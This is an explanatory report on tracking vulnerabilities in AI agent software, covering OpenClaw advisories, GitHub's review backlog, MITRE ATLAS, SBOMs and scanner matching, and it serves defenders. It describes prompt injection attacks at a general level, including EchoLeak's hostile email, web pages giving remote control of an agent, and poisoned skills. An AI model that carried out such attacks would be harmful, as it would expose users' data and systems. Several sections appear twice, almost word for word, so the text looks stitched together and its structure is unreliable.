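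Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that the count had reached 602 by 15 May. That is 132 more in 30 days, or 4.4 a day, so the pace had slowed only slightly. About a third of the 446 advisories they studied in detail were high or critical in severity.

*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest count for OpenClaw, 629 advisories on 23 September. This includes only advisories that GitHub had reviewed for its central database, while the May figure of 602 included all those published for the project, so the small difference doesn't mean that disclosures nearly stopped over the summer. OpenClaw still had more reviewed advisories than any other project, ahead of TensorFlow with 421.

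Other sources give much lower numbers. Li and colleagues cite public trackers that had recorded just over 100 advisories and just over 10 CVE records by April. The second figure may come from the heading of the *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), which gives 11 published CVE records in a copy from 11 March, although the table below it lists about 80. The list of OpenClaw flaws at Corgea, which sells code scanning, contains exactly 100 entries, which looks more like a page limit than a full count.

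### The dispute over 170 advisories

Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, reports that VulnCheck found more than 200 OpenClaw advisories published over about three weeks, 170 of them without CVE identifiers. VulnCheck's customers were asking about the advisories, and the company wanted each flaw to have an identifier before attackers began to exploit the flaw.

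VulnCheck first contacted two of OpenClaw's maintainers. One didn't answer, and the other replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." VulnCheck then called "dibs" on all 170 in a CVE working group. A CNA calls dibs to tell other CNAs informally that it intends to evaluate a flaw and may assign an identifier, so they don't duplicate work.

MITRE refused the request, saying that a dibs call must concern a specific vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria and that CNAs can't use one to label a whole supplier as "hot". VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format, and the working group closed the matter. Individual advisories could still get identifiers in other ways.

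Josh Bressers, then at the software security company Anchore and later at VulnCheck, called the refusal overly pedantic because someone had volunteered to do necessary work. MITRE also had a reasonable point, since a CNA has to decide whether each report describes a vulnerability and whether it duplicates another, and a list of 170 links doesn't show that anyone has made those decisions. But MITRE could have asked VulnCheck to submit the flaws one at a time and helped it do so quickly.

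The argument soon widened to whether anyone should depend on CVE identifiers. Alexandre Dulaunoy of CIRCL asked why a flaw needs one when it already has a public, documented GHSA identifier. He would treat several sources as equals instead of putting one authority at the top. Leonardo Lanzi, who heads the Italian incident-response team GARR-CERT, warned that a central list is a single point of failure. MITRE's contract nearly lapsed in 2025, which supports his warning.

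Gooding points out that vulnerability scanners, patch management systems and compliance rules mostly use CVE identifiers, so a flaw with only a GHSA identifier may not appear in any of them. Bressers agreed that more mature security teams already use other identifiers, but said many groups ignore anything that isn't a CVE. GHSA identifiers also can't replace the whole CVE list, because they don't cover closed-source products.

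Dulaunoy's position is the better guide for a security team, which can start work as soon as any reliable source describes a flaw. A maintainer has more reason to follow Bressers, because many users won't hear about a flaw without a CVE identifier. Requesting one takes fairly little effort. GitHub is a CNA and published 2,903 records in 2025, according to its *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. Even during the 2026 surge, it assigned identifiers for more than 90% of requests.

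Most of the flaws soon got CVE records despite the refusal. The project's page had 255 advisories on 10 March, and the tracker's table from the next day has CVE records for about a third of that number. More than half of those records date from 5 March, including CVE-2026-28452, which VulnCheck assigned. Kroah-Hartman counted 495 CVE records for OpenClaw by the end of June, when the project had published at least 602 advisories. If each record matches a separate advisory, at least about 18% of the advisories still had no CVE record.

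The evidence so far makes VulnCheck's concern about attackers less urgent. An undated listing, *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, has 401 CVE records for the package. Public exploit code exists for 11 of them, and none is in the KEV catalogue. The catalogue includes only flaws whose exploitation CISA has confirmed, so attackers may still have targeted OpenClaw users.

### GitHub's review backlog

Projects on GitHub can publish advisories on their repository pages, and GitHub's central Advisory Database collects these along with records from the NVD. GitHub's staff review some entries in the database, confirming the package's name, checking the affected and fixed versions against the release history, and looking for duplicates. Only reviewed entries trigger Dependabot, GitHub's tool for warning developers that their project uses a vulnerable package.

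On 21 August 2025, GitHub's advisory database held 288,604 advisories, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563, or about 8% (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*). Researchers at UC Irvine, whom Gooding cites, had earlier estimated that GitHub would need about 95 years to clear its unreviewed entries.

Both figures make the problem look worse than it is. The database imports NVD records for every kind of software, including routers and phones, but GitHub reviews only those that affect packages in the registries it supports. Most unreviewed entries may never need a review. The 8% is a good reason not to treat the whole database as reviewed, but it doesn't show that GitHub ignores 92% of the flaws in open-source packages. OpenClaw is on npm, a supported registry, and GitHub has reviewed hundreds of its advisories.

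Waiting time is a better measure of the backlog, and until 2026 it was short for advisories that began on a project's own page. Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* reports that, after June 2022, GitHub reviewed 95% of these advisories within five days. The median wait after a fix was released was two days for them and 28 days for advisories that came from the NVD. A project that publishes its own advisory therefore warns its users sooner.

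That advantage shrank when volume rose in 2026. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), projects went from publishing about 650 advisories a week in January to more than 5,000 in May. GitHub reviewed a record 1,560 that month, over five times its usual number, and still fell behind. Some entries take only a few minutes to review, but others take much longer because the project's name matches packages in several registries or the advisory doesn't list the affected versions.

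In their later study, Segal and colleagues measured how long GitHub took to review an advisory after a project published it. The median was 0.4 days for advisories that entered the central database in January, 5.7 days in May and 41.4 days in September. These figures leave out advisories still in the queue, so the typical wait may be longer. GitHub says it prioritises critical issues, but Segal and colleagues found that it reviewed advisories roughly in order of publication. If severe flaws are reviewed sooner, they are too few to change the overall pattern.

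A six-week delay matters for AI agents, which get new versions every few days. The OpenClaw flaw already had a fix when its advisory came out on 2 April. With September's median delay, a developer who relied on Dependabot would have received the warning in mid-May, but could have read it on the project's own page on 2 April.

### Reconciling the sources

A team that uses several sources needs one entry per flaw, with every identifier attached. The OpenClaw tracker, which security engineer Jerry Gamblin built using OpenClaw, does this automatically every hour. The same method works in a spreadsheet for a smaller product.

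1. **Collect.** The tracker reads the project's own advisory page, GitHub's central database and the CVE list. It needs all three, because an advisory can be on the project's page for weeks before it reaches the database. Some products also appear in several vendors' channels. GitHub issued CVE-2026-26030 for Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source kit for building agents, and Microsoft lists the same flaw in its own guide. Even a complete set of advisories leaves some reports out. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's security, found 180 concrete security reports among the project's ordinary GitHub issues, 43 of them still open.

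2. **Match aliases.** An alias is another identifier for the same flaw. The CVE record for CVE-2026-28452, as GCVE shows it, links to the advisory GHSA-h89v-j3x9-8wqj, so the two belong in one entry. Entries that GitHub has titled "Duplicate Advisory" need merging as well, and Corgea's list contains several for OpenClaw. Titles are not a safe basis for matching. In the tracker's table, CVE-2026-27009 and CVE-2026-27485 have the same title but different weakness types, and at least one of the titles appears to be wrong.

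3. **Search under earlier names.** The tracker recommends searching for `openclaw`, `clawdbot`, `moltbot` and `clawhub` (OpenClaw's marketplace for skills), as well as the purls `pkg:npm/openclaw` and `pkg:npm/clawdbot`. The page *openclaw clawdbot Vulnerabilities* lists ten CVE records under the product name `clawdbot`. The record for CVE-2026-25253 uses all three product names in its description but only the old one in its purl. The inventory needs the same searches, because a laptop that nobody has updated since January may still list the program as Clawdbot.

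4. **Record the fixed version.** Gamblin added this field after researchers pointed out that readers could mistake a count of advisories for a count of unpatched flaws. It also cuts the work down. At least 18 of the CVE records in the tracker's March table name 2026.2.14 as the first fixed version, so one upgrade deals with all of them. Where the fix is a commit, as in some of NVIDIA's bulletins, the team should record the commit and its date. GitHub's API doesn't provide the fixing commit, so Zhang and colleagues looked for it in OSV. They couldn't recover it for 130 of the 602 advisories.

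5. **Flag entries that are waiting for a CVE identifier.** The entry should keep its GHSA identifier as its main label, with a separate field for the CVE status: none, reserved, published or rejected. A regular check can then fill in the number when it arrives. If the team creates a new entry for every new CVE record instead, it will count the flaw twice and may reopen work it has already finished.

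Three OpenClaw flaws would look like this after the five steps:

| GHSA identifier | CVE identifier | Product name in the source | First fixed version | CVE status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-mc68-q9jw-2h3v | CVE-2026-24763 | clawdbot | 2026.1.29 | Published |
| GHSA-7ggg-pvrf-458v | CVE-2026-41391 | openclaw | 2026.3.31 | Published |
| GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3 | None listed | openclaw | To confirm from commit `d6affb1` | Check again |

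The last row comes from GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026), which lists the flaw only under its GHSA identifier. The flaw could expose OpenClaw's gateway credentials, so it belongs in the team's queue even if it never gets a CVE number.

On 9 February 2026 MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four OpenClaw incidents, the latest of which was six days old:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet.
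- Researchers published a poisoned skill as a demonstration.
- A researcher found CVE-2026-25253, which let an attacker take over a computer after one click on a link.
- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could give an attacker lasting remote control of the agent.

MITRE reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", which seems to contradict its statement in the same document that all the techniques had already been demonstrated or used elsewhere.

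### Why ATLAS can't tell anyone what to patch

An ATLAS technique has no field for affected versions or for a fix. But the CVE description of the one-click flaw, as the cloud security company Aviatrix reproduces it, covers OpenClaw before version 2026.1.29, so a team knows that it needs that version or a later one.

MITRE's techniques for the same attack include a malicious link, a change to the agent's configuration and an escape from its isolated environment. In February, MITRE listed the mitigation for all three as "Still Under Investigation". A team that consulted only ATLAS would have understood the attack but not known how to respond, even though the fix was already available.

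Upgrading removes one flaw, but attackers can still try the same technique. They may find another way to change an agent's configuration in the next version or in a competing product. Mitigations such as tighter permissions are meant for that longer-term problem and can also reduce the damage while a team waits for a patch.

### What ATLAS is good for

ATLAS helps most with risks that have no CVE identifier. For example, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw that allowed prompt injection through the fields of a chat message. The project fixed it in version 2026.4.23, but it still had no CVE identifier by mid-June. A team can file it under AML.T0051 with similar flaws that have CVE identifiers. The team can also use ATLAS to classify jailbreaks and malicious skills.

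It can also make a long list of flaws easier to understand. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted their 470 OpenClaw advisories into ten categories by the part of the system attacked. The three largest covered 317 advisories, or two thirds. A recurring cause of the 119 flaws in the code for messaging services was that the software identified senders by details the senders could change. Someone who read these advisories as a group instead of one at a time would see a design problem rather than 119 separate repairs, and might disconnect the messaging services until the developers had solved it.

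However, ATLAS alone would not have organised that list well, because only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text that the model reads, and most of the others belong under ordinary ATT&CK techniques. The same is true of AI products in general, since about two thirds of the AI-related CVE records that Maugeri identified were conventional flaws. Teams therefore need both catalogues, and the cross-references between them are one of the more useful parts of ATLAS.

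Teams can also use ATLAS to look for gaps in their defences. For each AI system, a team goes through the techniques and asks which control would stop each one and which log it would appear in. CyberDefenders says most teams discover that nobody records queries to their models or reviews the tools their agents use. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that without a shared vocabulary teams overlook risks or reduce the work to ticking boxes. Both claims come from experience rather than measurement, but the exercise takes little effort. MITRE provides the data in machine-readable form and a web tool for marking up the matrix. The Secure AI project has also written test scenarios, starting with prompt injection against a company chatbot.

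A marked cell shows only that some control exists, which may be a weak one.

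## MITRE ATLAS and other catalogues of attacks on AI

Once a flaw has a single entry with all its identifiers, the team can look up the kind of attack it allows. The most detailed catalogue is MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It describes methods of attacking AI systems in general, so it can supplement the CVE list but not replace it.

### What ATLAS contains

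MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers break into ordinary computer networks. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, it began as a matrix that MITRE built with Microsoft and others in 2020 and relaunched as ATLAS in 2021. MITRE still maintains it with outside help, and in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies for the latest round of work, including CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens.

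The catalogue has four main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as Initial Access or Exfiltration (getting data out).
- A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and some techniques have sub-techniques. Prompt injection is AML.T0051, and its indirect form, in which the instructions arrive in a web page or a database, is AML.T0051.001.
- A mitigation is a defence, such as limiting how many requests each user can send to a model.
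- A case study describes an attack on a particular system and labels its steps with techniques.

One case study covers a 2020 test by Microsoft's red team, employees who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. They queried an internal model until they could build a copy, found inputs that the copy got wrong, and used those inputs to make the original approve requests it should have refused. They did not touch the model's code, so there was no faulty line for a CVE record to describe.

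In the July 2026 data file, MITRE (2026) links 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics to their ATT&CK equivalents. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. The first covers how an attacker reaches a model, and the second covers preparation such as training a stand-in model to practise on.

Each technique also has a maturity level, which MITRE added in September 2025 (*Updates*, 2025). A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Attackers may never have used a "Realized" technique against the product a team runs, so the label can't replace the KEV catalogue.

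ATLAS has grown quickly since late 2025:

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | – | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 101 | about 70 | 35 (by August) | 57 |

The first two rows come from release notes by MITRE (2021) and from its 2025 updates page. The November figures are from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which takes them from MITRE's changelog. For May, AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) counts the techniques in a copy of MITRE's data file. CyberDefenders gives the number of case studies and an approximate total, from which the number of sub-techniques is derived. The number of mitigations is from EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026).

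MITRE moved ATLAS to monthly releases in spring 2026 and now numbers them by year and month. Release 2026.07 contains entries dated 31 July, and later releases have probably followed. A team that records an ATLAS technique should therefore record the release too.

### What MITRE added for agents

Much of the recent growth concerns agents. In September 2025 MITRE and the security company Zenity added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, including poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and sending data out through its tools. In October MITRE created the Lateral Movement tactic, which covers attackers moving from one system to another. According to its description, agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

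A wider industry project, Secure AI, began in 2024 and finished its latest phase with the April 2026 updates. Cunningham and Dotter say the project has produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies.

MITRE can also respond quickly to particular incidents. On 9 February 2026 MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four OpenClaw incidents, the latest of which was six days old:

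- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet.
- Researchers published a poisoned skill as a demonstration.
- A researcher found CVE-2026-25253, which let an attacker take over a computer after one click on a link.
- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could give an attacker lasting remote control of the agent.

MITRE reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". This seems inconsistent with its statement in the same document that researchers or attackers had already shown all the techniques elsewhere.

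### Why ATLAS can't tell anyone what to patch

An ATLAS technique has no field for affected versions or a fix. By contrast, the CVE description of the one-click flaw, as reproduced by the cloud security company Aviatrix, covers OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, so the team knows it needs that version or a later one.

MITRE's techniques for the same attack include a malicious link, a change to the agent's configuration and an escape from its isolated environment. In February, the mitigation column for all three read "Still Under Investigation". A team that used only ATLAS would have understood the attack but found no recommended defence against these steps, although a fixed version already existed.

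Upgrading removes one flaw, but attackers can still use the technique. They may find another way to change an agent's configuration in the next version or in a competing product. Mitigations such as tighter permissions are meant for this longer-term problem, but can also reduce the damage while a team waits for a patch.

### What ATLAS is good for

ATLAS helps most with risks that have no CVE identifier. For example, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw that allowed prompt injection through the fields of a chat message. The project fixed it in version 2026.4.23, but it still had no CVE identifier in mid-June. A team can file it under AML.T0051 with similar flaws that have CVE identifiers, and can classify jailbreaks and malicious skills in the same system.

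Grouping also makes a long list of flaws easier to understand. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted their 470 OpenClaw advisories into ten groups by the part of the system attacked. The three largest groups covered 317 advisories, or two thirds. In the 119 advisories on the code for messaging services, the recurring cause was that the software identified senders by details that could change. Someone who read these as a group, rather than as 119 separate repairs, would see a design problem and might disconnect the messaging services until the developers had solved it.

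However, ATLAS alone would not have organised that list well, because few of the advisories concerned prompt injection and most of the others fit ordinary ATT&CK techniques better. The same is probably true of AI products in general, since most of the AI-related CVE records Maugeri identified were conventional flaws. Teams therefore need both catalogues, and the cross-references between them are one of the more useful parts of ATLAS.

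Teams can also use ATLAS to look for gaps in their defences. For each AI system, a team checks which control would stop each technique and which log would reveal it. CyberDefenders says most teams discover that nobody records queries to their models or reviews the tools their agents use. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary overlook risks or reduce the work to ticking boxes. Both claims are based on experience rather than measurement, but the exercise takes little effort because MITRE provides machine-readable data and a web tool for marking up the matrix. The Secure AI project has also written test scenarios, starting with prompt injection against a company chatbot.

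A marked cell shows only that some control exists, which may be weak. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced the OpenClaw work for MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The centre also studied 144 detection rules for Windows logs and concluded that ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or how good the coverage is. ATLAS labels have the same weakness.

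Sundar also says the OpenClaw mapping revealed "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on, and MITRE suggests focusing on the most frequent ones. This ranking is based on only four incidents, all the work of researchers, so it may reflect what researchers like to test more than what criminals do.

### One prompt injection flaw, from CVE record to register

EchoLeak, the flaw that let an email extract internal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good example because it has a CVE record but no patch for customers to install. A team could label it like this:

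| Step | Label | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record | CVE-2025-32711 | The product and a severity score of 9.3 |
| Weakness type | CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting | The kind of mistake in the product |
| ATLAS technique | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection | The attacker's method |
| ATLAS mitigation | AML.M0020, Generative AI Guardrails | A general type of defence |
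| Register entry | "Copilot could disclose company data after reading a hostile email. Microsoft has fixed this case; similar flaws are possible." | The risk to this organisation |

Most rows could be classified in more than one way. CWE-1427 is the most specific match for the OpenClaw message flaw, but Tech Jacks Solutions put it under CWE-77, the older and broader type for command injection. A team should keep the type given in the CVE record so that it can still match the entry to outside databases, and add its own type in a separate field.

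The technique is indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrived in an email instead of coming from the user. MITRE's *Indirect* defines the technique by this separate channel. The tactic is less obvious because MITRE's data file puts prompt injection under Execution, while the definition in MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* also calls it a possible means of initial access. An analyst could reasonably add a second technique from the Exfiltration tactic, since the attack ended with data leaving the company.

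The mitigation is the vaguest label, because "Guardrails" in ATLAS covers keyword filters, checks by a second model, human approval of risky actions and much else. A vendor's own description is more useful. Microsoft (2025) says it isolates untrusted text from the user's instructions, tries to detect injected prompts and blocks known routes for sending data out. It also lists data governance, which customers can partly control, because Copilot can't leak a document that it has no permission to open. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, doesn't yet link any defences to its page for indirect prompt injection.

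### Other catalogues

Several other catalogues cover similar ground, but their entries describe different things.

MITRE's CWE list of weakness types has a few entries for AI. Besides CWE-1427, added in 2024, they include CWE-1426, for failing to check a generative model's output, and CWE-1039, for recognition systems that small changes to an input can fool. These entries are the easiest AI labels to combine with CVE records, which already have a field for CWE IDs.

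The NIST report AI 100-2 defines terms for attacks on machine learning and the defences against them. It separates attacks on predictive AI, such as poisoned training data, from attacks on generative AI, such as indirect prompt injection. It suits people writing policies or research papers.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists ten major risks for applications built on language models and has a similar list for agents. Many developers know these lists, but each item is very broad. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, for example, covers user prompts that change a model's behaviour "in unintended ways", which could include accidents, while MITRE's definition requires an adversary.

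The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects failures of particular models and systems, including security problems and biased or unreliable output. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of AI systems causing harm or nearly causing it. Its entries often don't involve a security flaw, so they are more useful for showing managers what can go wrong than for finding flaws to fix.

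| Catalogue | Unit of record | Curator | Update rate | Still maintained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE entries for AI | Type of weakness | MITRE | Several releases a year | Yes |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Class of attack or defence | NIST | Editions in January 2024 and March 2025 | Probably, but check for a newer edition |
| OWASP lists | Category of risk | OWASP volunteers | Every year or two | Yes; the list for agents dates from December 2025 |
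| AI Vulnerability Database | Failure of a model or system, with supporting reports | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit | No fixed schedule | Unclear; check the date of the newest entry |
| AI Incident Database | Event involving harm or near harm | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Continuous, after review by editors | Active through 2025 |

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques among the main additions in ATT&CK version 20, released on 13 October 2026. As ATT&CK and ATLAS overlap more, analysts will increasingly find two possible MITRE labels for one attack. For a team that already reports in ATT&CK terms, the simplest rule is to use ATLAS only when the attack depends on the model.

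### How far to trust a mapping

People make many of these mappings by hand and often disagree. Tech Jacks Solutions mapped its prompt injection flaw to the ATT&CK techniques for attacking a public-facing application and running commands, although ATLAS has an entry for prompt injection. Suwansathit and colleagues took five attack stages from ATT&CK and added a sixth, "context manipulation", for corrupting what the model reads. ATLAS has no such stage and instead puts prompt injection under Execution and poisoning an agent's memory under Persistence.

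Some published mappings are too weak to use. Aviatrix lists different techniques on two pages that both cite CVE-2026-25253. One page includes phishing, and the other includes brute force, with a note that Aviatrix identified the techniques "for SEO/filtering", meaning to help people find the page. The pages also conflict on whether attackers had exploited the flaw. They seem to cover different incidents, which may explain part of the difference, but a team shouldn't copy either list into its records without checking it.

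No published study seems to have measured how often two analysts choose the same ATLAS technique for the same flaw. The nearest evidence comes from severity scoring, where pairs of specialists at the Office of Inspector General rarely chose identical CVSS inputs. Agreement on a single ATLAS technique could be higher, because a CVSS score requires several judgements, or lower, because ATLAS has more than 100 techniques.

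*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into 28 cells by the layer of the system involved and how long an attack takes to unfold. Seven cells have no published defence, and three of those contain documented attacks. But Chu sorted the papers alone, so there is no measure of whether a second person would agree. Chu also warns that any count could be off by one, which would be enough to close the gap in a cell with no papers.

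Chu also objects to catalogues arranged by type of attack, because one type can include attacks that need different defences. ATLAS avoids part of the problem by separating memory poisoning from prompt injection. Still, AML.T0051.001 applies to both a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and an agent that can make payments, though the agent needs much stronger protection.

MITRE also changes entries that teams have already used. It renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025. The May 2026 release listed "Publish Poisoned Datasets" as a technique. By July, poisoned datasets had become a sub-technique with a new number, AML.T0115.000, and the old entry seems to be gone. Most ATLAS identifiers are stable, though not all, and CyberDefenders gives their stability as one reason to recommend ATLAS.

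The July file also contains at least one wrong cross-reference. The entry on guardrails links "AI Telemetry Logging" to AML.M0021, the number for "Generative AI Guidelines", so software that follows the number would record the wrong defence.

Even a catalogue updated monthly lags behind an agent that gets new versions every few days, and new editions from NIST and OWASP take a year or more. The delay matters little for techniques, because the same label can fit prompt injection flaws found in 2025 and 2026, but it matters more for mitigations. MITRE described the OpenClaw attacks within days but had no defence to list for several steps, so a team shouldn't delay an available patch while it looks for the right label.

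## Matching vulnerability records to the AI software in use

An ATLAS label describes a kind of attack, but a team also has to know whether it runs the affected product. CNAs published about 550 CVE records a day in October 2026, most of them for software that any given organisation doesn't use. If the organisation keeps an inventory of its software, a program can compare the records against it and report only the matches, so nobody has to read every record and ask colleagues whether they have the product.

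### What an AI inventory has to list

An ordinary software inventory lists installed programs and their versions. That works reasonably well for GPU drivers and model servers but misses much of an agent's setup. Users often add an MCP server as a few lines in a configuration file, or a skill as a folder of text and scripts, and the operating system doesn't register either as an installed program.

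| Item | What to record | Why an ordinary inventory falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Name, version, source and hash | A model is a data file, not a program |
| Drivers, frameworks and model servers | Exact version and whether a network can reach them | Python packages may sit inside a project's own folder |
| Agents and agent frameworks | Version, earlier product names and permissions | Permissions affect how much harm a flaw can do |
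| MCP servers | Package, version, start command and the application that uses them | One laptop can have several copies |
| Skills and plug-ins | Source, installation date and hash | Many have no version number |
| Coding tools on laptops | Version, extensions and approval settings | Each developer may have a different setup |
| Hosted services | Provider, model name, settings and connected data | The customer has nothing installed |

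A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so if a model turns out to be malicious, a team can use its hash to find every copy.

Settings belong in the inventory because whether a flaw matters can depend on them. For example, two companies may run the same release of Ray when only one has authentication turned on, and a list of version numbers wouldn't show the difference.

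### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, including the components inside those components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from more than a dozen countries, sets out what every SBOM should contain. The July update added a hash and a licence for each component, among other fields. The document applies to AI software and online services, but leaves out the extra information they may need.

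In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed a voluntary list of the extra information that an SBOM for an AI system should include. The list has seven groups of fields, covering the SBOM itself, the whole AI system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the SBOM should give a name, producer, version, date and hash, and at least one identifier such as a CPE or purl.

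Most organisations that produce SBOMs use one of two file formats, and both can describe AI:

| | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | OWASP; also an Ecma standard | Linux Foundation; also an ISO standard since 2021 |
| Models | A type of component, with an attached "model card" | An AI profile, added in version 3.0 |
| AI details | Intended uses, limitations, training parameters, datasets and performance | Type of model, training information, limitations and safety risks |
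| Datasets | Components or entries in the model card | A separate profile with source, size and known bias |

Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7, which can also list services and vulnerabilities. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the two formats as comparable in their core abilities, so a team can choose whichever its scanner reads better.

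Most publishers supply far less information than the formats allow. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an OWASP tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every resulting file had a name, version and purl, but the average completeness score was 54 out of 100. On average, the files scored under 20% for model-card information. About 39% listed a dataset, and 211 had a meaningful description of the model. The score measures whether the fields are filled in, not whether their contents are correct.

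The name, version and purl are the most useful fields for matching, but even a perfect entry will rarely produce a match because few CVE records concern models. If someone finds that a public dataset has been poisoned, a company can't tell from these files which of its models were trained on it, because the dataset names are missing.

Neither format can track changes that a provider makes to a hosted model. An SBOM describes software at one moment, but the provider can later replace the model, its filters or its standing instructions without changing the name customers see. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes including a hash of the model file, but customers of a hosted model never receive that file. Under the G7 guidance, SBOM authors mark the version as unknown when the producer doesn't give one, which leaves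 a scanner nothing to compare with vulnerability records.

A vendor's SBOM also won't list MCP servers or skills that users add later. The team can start its inventory of agents from the SBOM, but it has to add what is on each machine.

### How matching works

Matching takes five steps, and each can introduce errors:

1. Normalise the name. The program converts names to a common form, for example by treating `huggingface_hub` and `huggingface-hub` as the same Python package. It also needs a list of earlier names, such as Clawdbot for OpenClaw.

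2. Match the identifier. If the record and the inventory both have a purl, the program compares the registry and package name, such as `pkg:pypi/torch`. Otherwise it compares the vendor and product in the CPE. Purls are usually more reliable for open-source packages, while drivers and commercial products generally need CPEs. A record with neither identifier often needs a person to check it.

3. Compare versions. The program checks whether the installed version is in the affected range. It has to understand version numbers, because 2.10 comes after 2.9 but sorts before it as text. PyTorch builds for Nvidia chips can have suffixes, such as 2.5.1+cu124. A careless comparison places that build after 2.5.1 and therefore outside a range that ends there.

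4. Follow indirect dependencies. An agent may use a library that uses another library with the flaw. The program has to repeat the comparison for every component, however deep.

5. Check reachability. The program, or a developer, looks for a path from the application's starting point to the vulnerable code. If there is none, the flaw may be harmless in that application.

Searching by keyword skips the first two steps and gives poor results. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that a search of the NVD for "MCP" in February 2026 returned 116 records, only 35 of which directly concerned open-source MCP servers. The paper's final collection had 53 vulnerabilities, so at least 18 came from other sources.

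The best source for indirect dependencies is a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in an installation. An ordinary project file lists only the packages a developer asked for, often with a range of acceptable versions. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) tested two SBOM tools on the lock files of 2,414 open-source projects in four programming languages. The tools produced identical lists with no missing packages.

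That result shows only that the tools can read a lock file, because the researchers also used the lock files as the correct answer. It doesn't show that the file covers everything in use. A model server, for example, may depend on a GPU driver that no Python lock file lists.

Lock files are also hard to obtain for many Python projects, and much AI software uses Python. Zhou and colleagues tried to generate them automatically for 220 Python projects that had none and succeeded with 42 (19%), compared with 96% for Rust. They blame Python's many competing build tools and think developers could solve most cases by choosing the right tool.

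### A false match and a missed match

Suppose a company runs an agent on a Linux server. Its inventory lists the Python packages Requests 2.32.3, which fetches web pages, and `torch` 2.5.1, which runs models.

| Inventory entry | CVE record | Scanner's result | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests 2.32.3 | CVE-2024-47081, fixed in 2.32.4 | Alert | Already fixed |
| `torch` 2.5.1 | CVE-2025-32434, PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier | No alert | Vulnerable |

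The Requests flaw can cause the library to send stored login details to the wrong server. In this example, the maintainers of the company's Linux distribution have backported the fix, which means they copied it into their own build of 2.32.3 without adopting the new version number. The scanner compares 2.32.3 with the fixed version, 2.32.4, and raises a false alarm. To avoid this, the inventory has to record the Linux package's full version number, and the scanner has to use the distribution's security advisories.

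The PyTorch flaw lets a malicious model file run code when a program loads the file. Developers install PyTorch under the name `torch`, but this scanner looks for a product called `pytorch`, so it misses the flaw. It would find the flaw if it used the purl `pkg:pypi/torch` and a database that lists the same package name.

The missed match is the more dangerous error, because an engineer can dismiss the Requests alert but never gets one for PyTorch.

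### Vulnerable packages in language-model projects

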